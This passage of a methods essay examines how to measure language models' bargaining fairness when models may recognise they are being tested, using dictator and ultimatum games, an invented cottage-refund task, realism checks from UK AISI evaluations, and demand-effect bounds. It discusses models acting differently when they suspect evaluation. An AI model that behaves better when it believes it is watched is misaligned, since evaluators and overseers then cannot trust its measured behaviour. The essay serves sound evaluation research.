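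To tell these possibilities apart, the researcher could apply the same intervention to a real request to divide a bonus that gives no sign of being a test. If the model's offers also fall by about 0.2 there, the intervention probably makes it less fair in general. If they fall only in the bare game, test recognition is a better explanation for the original generosity. The model could still suspect a test in the bonus request without mentioning it, so the comparison depends on how ordinary that request looks.

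A direction may also contain components other than fairness. One taken from runs in which the model treats the game as a puzzle may overlap with self-interest or calculation, and removing it could raise offers. If the researcher combines runs in which the model perceives different purposes, the effects could then partly cancel, as the opposite shifts did in Knecht and colleagues' political questions. Using a separate direction for each purpose would avoid this, but only if the researcher can find enough runs in which the model clearly perceives only one purpose.

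## Designing a realistic bargaining test and what its results can show

To learn how a model bargains in ordinary work, a researcher can embed the bargaining in a larger job, where dividing money is only a small part of the task. The model may then have less reason to suspect a test. The researcher has to change how the problem looks without changing the problem itself, which the currency-trade disguise did not do. No published study appears to have matched a fairness game to an embedded task in this way and measured test recognition in both, but the methods exist separately in research on bargaining games, human subjects and safety evaluations.

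### Building the task

In an invented example, Anna and Ben meet through a travel website and agree to share a holiday cottage, which Anna books. The owner cancels. The booking company refunds what each of them paid and sends Anna another $100 to compensate them both for the inconvenience. Its terms let her decide how much to pass on to Ben. Anna asks her AI assistant to deal with the company's email, and the assistant has to choose how much to send him, from $0 to $100.

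This is a dictator game in which the model acts for the dictator. The task has to make clear whose money it is. If the company had paid Anna the whole cost of the booking, half of it would already belong to Ben, and sending him that half would repay a debt. In this task, both have their own money back, so the extra $100 is a windfall, as in the plain dictator game.

The task should also describe the payoffs completely. It should say that Ben can't contest Anna's decision and that they don't expect to deal with each other again, since a generous payment might otherwise earn Anna a favour later. Anna shouldn't ask the assistant to "be fair" or to "keep as much as possible", because the test would then measure obedience.

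The plain game needs the same features. The dictator prompt in *BehaviorBench* would be a poor match because it makes the model a player rather than an adviser and doesn't say where the $100 came from. In Cook and colleagues' plain game, Llama 4 Scout offered far more as a player than as an adviser, so a difference in role alone could produce a large gap in offers.

| Feature | Plain game | Refund task |
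|---|---|---|
| Model's role | Acts for Player A | Acts for Anna |
| Money | $100 windfall, paid to Player A | $100 windfall, paid to Anna |
| Other party | Player B, who must accept | Ben, who can't contest the decision |
| Later dealings | None | None |
| Possible choices | $0 to $100 | $0 to $100 |
| Way of answering | Payment tool | Payment tool |

The two versions still differ in the names, the setting and the surrounding emails. These differences make up what the experiment calls presentation.

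A refund is also a better choice than a sale because the same social norm plausibly applies in both versions. Niszczota and Antoniou say that people give in the dictator game partly because the norm is an equal split, and that they feel discomfort depending on how far they depart from it. An equal split is an obvious standard for Anna and Ben too, because they suffered the same inconvenience, whereas sellers aren't expected to hand over half the value of their goods.

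In an ultimatum version, the company could offer the $100 on condition that both customers sign the same settlement within a week. The assistant proposes a split, and if Ben refuses to sign, neither customer gets anything.

The researcher should also decide in advance how to treat invalid answers. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a guide to such experiments, reviews 12 published papers and finds that only four report how many invalid answers they received. Some models replied that an AI can't accept payment or make its own decisions. If a model refuses mainly when it suspects a test, excluding refusals would remove many of the runs in which it suspected one.

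### Writing many versions of the same game

One refund story is not enough, because the model may respond to a detail peculiar to that story. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, made an early attempt to produce many stories with the same underlying game. They asked paid workers and a GPT-3 model to write scenarios and to explain the incentives in separate fields. For a prisoner's dilemma, for example, the writer had to explain why each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. In other fields, the writer explained why the parties would meet only once or why they would meet again, so the researchers could change that feature and leave the rest alone.

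Chan and colleagues used a model to generate a total of 400 scenarios for the dictator and ultimatum games, but reviewers accepted only 29 per cent of them. Judging the scenarios was also difficult. For the prisoner's dilemma, the false positive rate reached 0.85, so most of the unsuitable scenarios passed.

In one of the dictator scenarios that Chan and colleagues chose as a particularly good fit, a wealthy man called Charles wants to share his money with a childhood friend who is in financial trouble. Because the story already states that Charles wants to give, we learn little about the model from a generous answer. Their dictator game also offered only a generous, an equal and a stingy split, which is too coarse to detect a change of a few percentage points in the offer.

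They also found it extremely hard to explain why a rejected proposer should lose money. In their ultimatum game, as in Cook and colleagues' dictator game, only the receiver loses by rejecting. Requiring both customers to sign avoids this problem.

Current models write much better stories than GPT-3 did, but a researcher still shouldn't rely on one to judge whether the payoffs are right. It is safer to fix the payoffs in a short program and let a model write only the emails around them. The program calculates what Anna and Ben receive after every possible choice, and the researcher rejects any email that contradicts those payoffs.

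*GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) shows which other features researchers need to specify when the parties can talk. Its framework for bargaining, price negotiation and persuasion games lets them set the number of rounds, what each side knows about the other, the stakes, and whether the players exchange free text or only numbers. In more than 80,000 games between 13 models, no model did best throughout, and a model's results depended strongly on which model it played against.

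If another model plays Ben in the ultimatum version, changing that model could change the offers Anna's assistant makes, even if the assistant stays the same. The researcher can avoid this by recording the assistant's first offer before Ben replies, or by using the same fixed replies for every model. The researcher also needs to consider any message sent with the offer, because the other side may react differently to the same division depending on the reason given. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which one side justifies a 40–60 split by the other's expertise, or else by its own earlier investment.

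### Checking the task against real work

A story that looks realistic to its author may still look like a test to a model. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed a way to check whether it does, described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. Their evidence comes from safety evaluations of AI research assistants, not bargaining games.

The researchers built a simulated workplace in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user and made up the tool results, while the model under test did the work. They took records of the institute's staff using Claude Code, a coding assistant, had a model summarise each one as a task, and reran those tasks in the simulated workplace. They then showed models a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which came from an evaluation.

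Because the tasks were of the same kind, any clue had to come mainly from the simulated surroundings. The best judge, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time, and most models scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But the judges identified simulations much more reliably when the scenarios gave models a chance to sabotage safety research, and they often noted that these situations were unusually sensitive. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* concludes that the improved simulation mostly removed awareness caused by the surroundings, but not awareness caused by the task.

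A bargaining researcher could make the same two comparisons. With users' permission, she would collect records of assistants handling shared bills, refunds and bonuses, and re-run those tasks in a simulated inbox. If judges could tell the simulation from the records, she would need to improve the inbox or the tools. She would then put the cottage refund into the same inbox. If the judges' accuracy rose from, say, 52 to 80 per cent, the refund itself would be the likely cause, perhaps because companies rarely let one customer decide what another receives, and more realistic emails wouldn't fix that.

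Accuracy far below 50 per cent would also be a warning, because a judge that is wrong 80 per cent of the time can tell the transcripts apart but labels them the wrong way round.

The AISI method also lets the model that runs the simulation return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach if the model under test mentions a test. This helps to find a believable scenario, but it would bias the average offer. If offers are higher in runs where the model mentions a test, replacing those runs lowers the average. The researcher should therefore use retries only while developing the task, and count every run afterwards.

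Once the assistant has sent the money, the researcher measures whether it recognised the test. She can make two copies of the finished conversation, then ask the assistant in one whether the conversation came from a test and in the other what it thinks the task was for, so that neither question influences the other or the offer. She should ask the same questions about the real records for comparison.

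The answers may still be inaccurate. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) compared what open models stated about hidden facts in strategic games, such as an opponent's card, with what a simple classifier could read from the models' internal activations. The classifier's readings were more accurate in four of five comparisons. The study didn't cover beliefs about being tested, but its results are a reason not to treat a model's answer as a direct record of what the model had recognised.

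### Crossing presentation with a test cue

Suppose that the researcher has run both versions and found a lower offer in the refund task. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Offer if aware | Offer if unaware | Runs in which the model is aware | Average offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain game | 0.50 | 0.42 | 90% | 0.492 |
| Refund task | 0.30 | 0.22 | 30% | 0.244 |

The averages come from weighting the two offers by how often each occurs:

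Plain game: 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.492

Refund task: 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.22 = 0.244

The gap in offers between the two versions is 0.248. Test recognition raises the offer by 0.08 in both versions and is 60 percentage points more common in the plain game, so it explains 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.048 of the gap. The other 0.200 comes from the presentation. Attributing the whole gap to test recognition would overstate its role by a factor of about five.

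This calculation assumes that awareness has the same effect in both versions. Suppose instead that it lowers the offer in the refund task, from 0.22 to 0.14, because a model that suspects a test there tries to prove its loyalty to Anna. The average in the task becomes 0.196 and the gap 0.296. Reducing awareness in the plain game to 30 per cent would narrow the gap by 0.048, but raising awareness in the task to 90 per cent would widen it by the same amount. How much of the gap recognition explains would therefore depend on which version's awareness we changed. The difference between the unaware offers, 0.42 − 0.22 = 0.20, would be the same in either case, so it is more useful to report.

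In practice, the researcher doesn't know the aware and unaware offers. She could sort the runs by what the model wrote, but runs that mention a test may differ in other ways. She can instead run each version with and without a test cue, which gives four conditions. The cue could be a sentence stating that the conversation is part of an evaluation, replaced in the other runs by an unrelated sentence of similar length. Suppose the cue raises awareness to 100 per cent in the plain game and 90 per cent in the refund task, and that awareness again adds 0.08 in both.

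| | Without the cue | With the cue | Change in the offer | Change in awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain game | 0.492 | 0.500 | 0.008 | 10 points |
| Refund task | 0.244 | 0.292 | 0.048 | 60 points |

The cue changes the offer six times as much in the refund task, which could suggest that models are more sensitive to being tested when they do real work. But this happens only because the model already recognised most of the plain games. To correct for that, the researcher divides the change in the offer by the change in awareness:

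Plain game: 0.008 / 0.10 = 0.08

Refund task: 0.048 / 0.60 = 0.08

The result estimates the average effect of test awareness in the runs where the cue changed whether the model recognised the test. This estimate is valid only if the cue affects offers through awareness alone. A cue that mentions ethics or skill would also reveal the test's purpose, so the researcher should use a neutral cue first and study different purposes in separate conditions.

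The division also depends on measuring awareness correctly. If the follow-up questions detected only a 30-point rise in awareness in the refund task, the estimated effect would be 0.16, twice the true effect.

The plain game needs many more runs than the task. If offers have a standard deviation of 0.15, the researcher needs about 80 runs in each condition for the task's change of 0.048 to be twice its standard error, and about 2,800 for the plain game's change of 0.008. A plain game that nearly every model recognises is therefore poorly suited to measuring the effect of recognition, even though the concern arose there.

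### Bounding the effect of a guessed purpose

Researchers can bound demand effects by deliberately creating them in both directions. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) did this in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, with about 19,000 people across 11 standard tasks. Some people read a weak hint that the researchers expected participants to give more (or less) than they normally would. Others read a strong hint that giving more (or less) would do the researchers a favour.

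The table shows average offers in the dictator game when people played for real money.

| Hint | Give less | No hint | Give more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.318 | 0.313 | 0.382 |
| Strong | 0.251 | 0.282 | 0.434 |

If the hints outweigh whatever people had already guessed about what the researcher wanted, the offer they would make without trying to please the researcher lies between about 0.32 and 0.38 based on the weak hints, and between 0.25 and 0.43 based on the strong ones. The average offer without a weak hint falls just outside the first range, but by little enough to be chance. Across all the tasks, the weak hints moved behaviour by an average of 0.13 standard deviations and the strong ones by about 0.6. De Quidt and colleagues conclude that demand effects in typical experiments are probably modest.

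A model may start with a much firmer guess than a person does, and de Quidt and colleagues' formula shows why that matters. Let q, from 0 to 1, be how strongly the game itself suggests that the researcher wants generosity, and t how informative the hint seems. On a scale from −1 (certain that she wants a low offer) to 1 (certain that she wants a high one), the subject's belief is

(q − t) / (1 − q · t) after a hint to give less

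(q + t) / (1 + q · t) after a hint to give more

Suppose a model would offer 0.42 if it didn't care what the researcher wanted, and that it adds 0.10 times its belief that the researcher wants a larger offer. If that belief starts at q = 0.8, the model offers 0.50 without a hint. With hints of strength t = 0.5, it offers 0.47 when told to give less and 0.51 when told to give more. This range excludes 0.42 because the hint to give less is too weak to overturn the model's initial belief. With t = 0.9, the offers are 0.38 and 0.52, a wider range that includes 0.42. A researcher who preferred the narrower range because it looked more precise would therefore rule out the correct value.

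A researcher who used this method on a model would therefore have to ask it afterwards how she wanted it to behave, as de Quidt and colleagues asked their participants. If the model still answers that she wanted generosity after a hint to give less, she needs a stronger hint.

But the strong wording could also fail because a model trained to follow instructions may read a request for a favour as an order. It might then give nothing after one hint and everything after the other, so the range between the two offers would include every possible offer. A researcher would probably learn more from a mild hint repeated in several wordings.

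She would also need to check that the model doesn't do the opposite of what she suggests. In de Quidt and colleagues' repeated games, about 65 per cent of people moved in the direction of the strong hint, 30 per cent didn't move and 5 per cent moved the other way. A model that took a hint to give less as a temptation to behave badly might give more. She can test for this by running the same model many times from the same starting point, with and without each hint.

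Sobotka and colleagues found that in strategic games, beliefs written into the prompt influenced models' actions more than beliefs the models had formed internally. The result is encouraging for this method because, if it also applies to beliefs about what a tester wants, an explicit hint should often outweigh a model's unstated guess.

The method fits the plain game much better than the refund task. In the refund task, an email telling the assistant that researchers expect it to give less would reveal the test. If Anna gave the hint instead, the assistant would have good reason to follow it, because it works for her. De Quidt and colleagues similarly note that when an experimenter acts as an employer, a worker's response to what the employer seems to want may be part of the behaviour under study rather than an error.

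The bounds also leave out part of the effect of recognition, because they cover only a model's tendency to do what the researcher wants. A model that offers half only because it learned that people often do so could make the same offer after every hint. Its bounds would be very narrow, though it might offer much less in a task that it didn't recognise as the dictator game.

### Whether to tell the model about the experiment

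Disguising a test has its own drawback, which Gui and Toubia (2023) identified in a study of shopping, *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They asked GPT-4o mini, in the role of a customer, whether it would buy each of 40 products at prices from zero to twice the normal price. They also surveyed about 1,000 people. People's demand fell as the price rose, while the model's demand first rose and then fell.

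To find out why, Gui and Toubia had the model fill in details that the prompt left blank. When the prompt gave a higher price, the model also filled in higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for competing products. These prices do tend to rise together in ordinary shops, but the researchers wanted to change one price and keep everything else the same.

The cottage refund could have the same problem. If the researcher raises it from $100 to $2,000, the model may assume that the booking was more expensive or that Ben suffered more. A change in the offer would then not be a response to the stake alone. She could check by leaving the booking price blank, asking the model to fill it in, and seeing whether its guess rises with the refund.

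Stating the missing facts helps only up to a point. When Gui and Toubia added the price of a competing product to the prompt, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than that product. Real customers often don't compare prices so strictly. In another test, adding some personal details made the predictions more accurate, but adding more made them less accurate. A long description of Ben's finances could similarly lead the assistant to treat his need as the point of the task.

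Gui and Toubia therefore recommend telling the model about the experiment, including that the researchers chose the price at random. For GPT-4o mini, this reduced the average error in the predicted chance of a purchase from 0.532 to 0.397. Accuracy also improved for every other GPT model they tested, by 1 to more than 60 per cent. But the prompt that disclosed the experiment also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting what customers would do, and some of the improvement may have come from that change.

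Their advice also serves a different aim, which is to predict how people behave. They could therefore check the model's answers against people's choices. A researcher who studies how a model itself treats Ben has no human answer to match, and disclosure would give the model a very strong cue that it is being tested.

A partial solution is to explain the random amount within the story. The booking company could run a promotion that sets the size of each goodwill payment by lottery. The assistant would then know that the amount doesn't depend on the booking or on Ben, and it wouldn't need to know about the experiment. But a lottery may look odd, so the researcher would have to repeat the realism check with it included.

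Gui and Toubia make a convincing case for disclosure in studies that simulate human players. But disguising the test is better for predicting how a model will behave at work, provided that the researcher checks how the model fills in the details she leaves out.

### What a score can be used for

Even a score from a game that the model recognises may be useful, depending on what someone wants to do with it.

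Researchers can compare two models if recognising the test affects both equally. For example, if recognition raises the offers of two hypothetical models, X and Y, by 0.20 each, the gap between their offers stays the same. If recognition affects one model more than the other, the ranking can be wrong.

| | Offer if unaware | Runs in which the model is aware | Average offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.30 | 60% | 0.42 |
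| Model Y | 0.34 | 20% | 0.38 |

Y is more generous whenever both models are unaware, and also whenever both are aware. X still has the higher average, because it recognises the test more often. If awareness has the same effect e on both models, the difference between their averages is

(B_X − B_Y) + e · (p_X − p_Y)

where B is a model's unaware offer and p its rate of awareness. Here that is −0.04 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.04.

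Real models can differ widely in how often they recognise a test. In AISI's safety scenarios, Souly and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3 per cent of cases when it reasoned first, compared with 17.1 per cent for the Opus 4.5 preview. If recognition rates in a bargaining test differed by that much and awareness added 0.08 to offers, the gap between the two models' average offers would change by about 0.015. That change could reverse the order of two models with nearly equal offers, but not of models as far apart as GPT-5 mini and the larger Llama in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum games.

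A researcher can reduce the problem by telling every model that it is being tested and giving each the same stated purpose. The comparison is then fair, but it ranks the models by how they behave when they know they are being tested.

Tracking successive versions of one model has the same weakness, and developers may be less alert to it because the prompts stay the same. Suppose the average offer rises from 0.40 to 0.46 after an update, while the rate at which the model recognises the test rises from 30 to 80 per cent. If recognising the test adds 0.12 to an offer, the 50-point rise in recognition accounts for the whole increase. A developer should therefore measure recognition again for every version. Counting how often a model mentions a test is not enough, since Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than its predecessor but identified more of them when asked.

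Estimates of inequality aversion suffer more than average offers do. Take the version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula in which the penalty grows with the square of the lead:

U = (1 − s) − β · (1 − 2s)²

The best offer is s = ½ − 1/(8β), so a researcher who observes s would calculate β = 1 / (4 · (1 − 2s)). In the invented plain game, the unaware offer of 0.42 gives a β of about 1.6, and the measured average of 0.492 gives 15.6. Recognition raises the offer by only 0.072 but makes the aversion to being ahead look ten times as strong, because β rises steeply as the offer approaches half. In the refund task, where offers are lower, recognition raises the estimate only from 0.45 to 0.49. Parameters estimated from a game that models recognise can still summarise the offers made in that game, but researchers should not use them to simulate a real market.

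To predict how a model will behave in use, a company needs an embedded task that resembles the planned work. It shouldn't necessarily adjust the result to zero awareness, because a model may suspect a test during real work too. Souly and colleagues point out that if the same tasks occur in evaluation and in use, suspicion caused by the task should arise in both. If the assistant suspected a test in 10 per cent of real refunds, the best prediction in the invented example would be 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.228. The plain game's 0.492 would be more than twice as high, and even its unaware offer would be a poor prediction. The company should compare its prediction with a sample of real cases before relying on it, since the embedded task may still lack something that affects the offer.

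Attributing values to a model is the hardest use of the results to justify, even if the researcher removes the effect of recognition. The invented model gives Ben 0.22 when it doesn't recognise a test. That could reflect little concern for equality, or a view that an assistant shouldn't give away its client's money. In the ultimatum version, a high offer may not even reflect the model's estimate of what Ben will accept. In Sobotka and colleagues' strategic games, models would have earned more in about 95 per cent of games by acting on the beliefs that the researchers read from their activations.

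A researcher could separate loyalty from indifference by changing whom the assistant works for. If it worked for the booking company and had to divide the $100 between Anna and Ben, it would have no client to favour. An equal split would then suggest that the low offer came from loyalty to Anna. If the assistant still gave Ben much less than Anna, loyalty couldn't explain the difference, and the researcher would need another explanation, such as Anna having made the booking.
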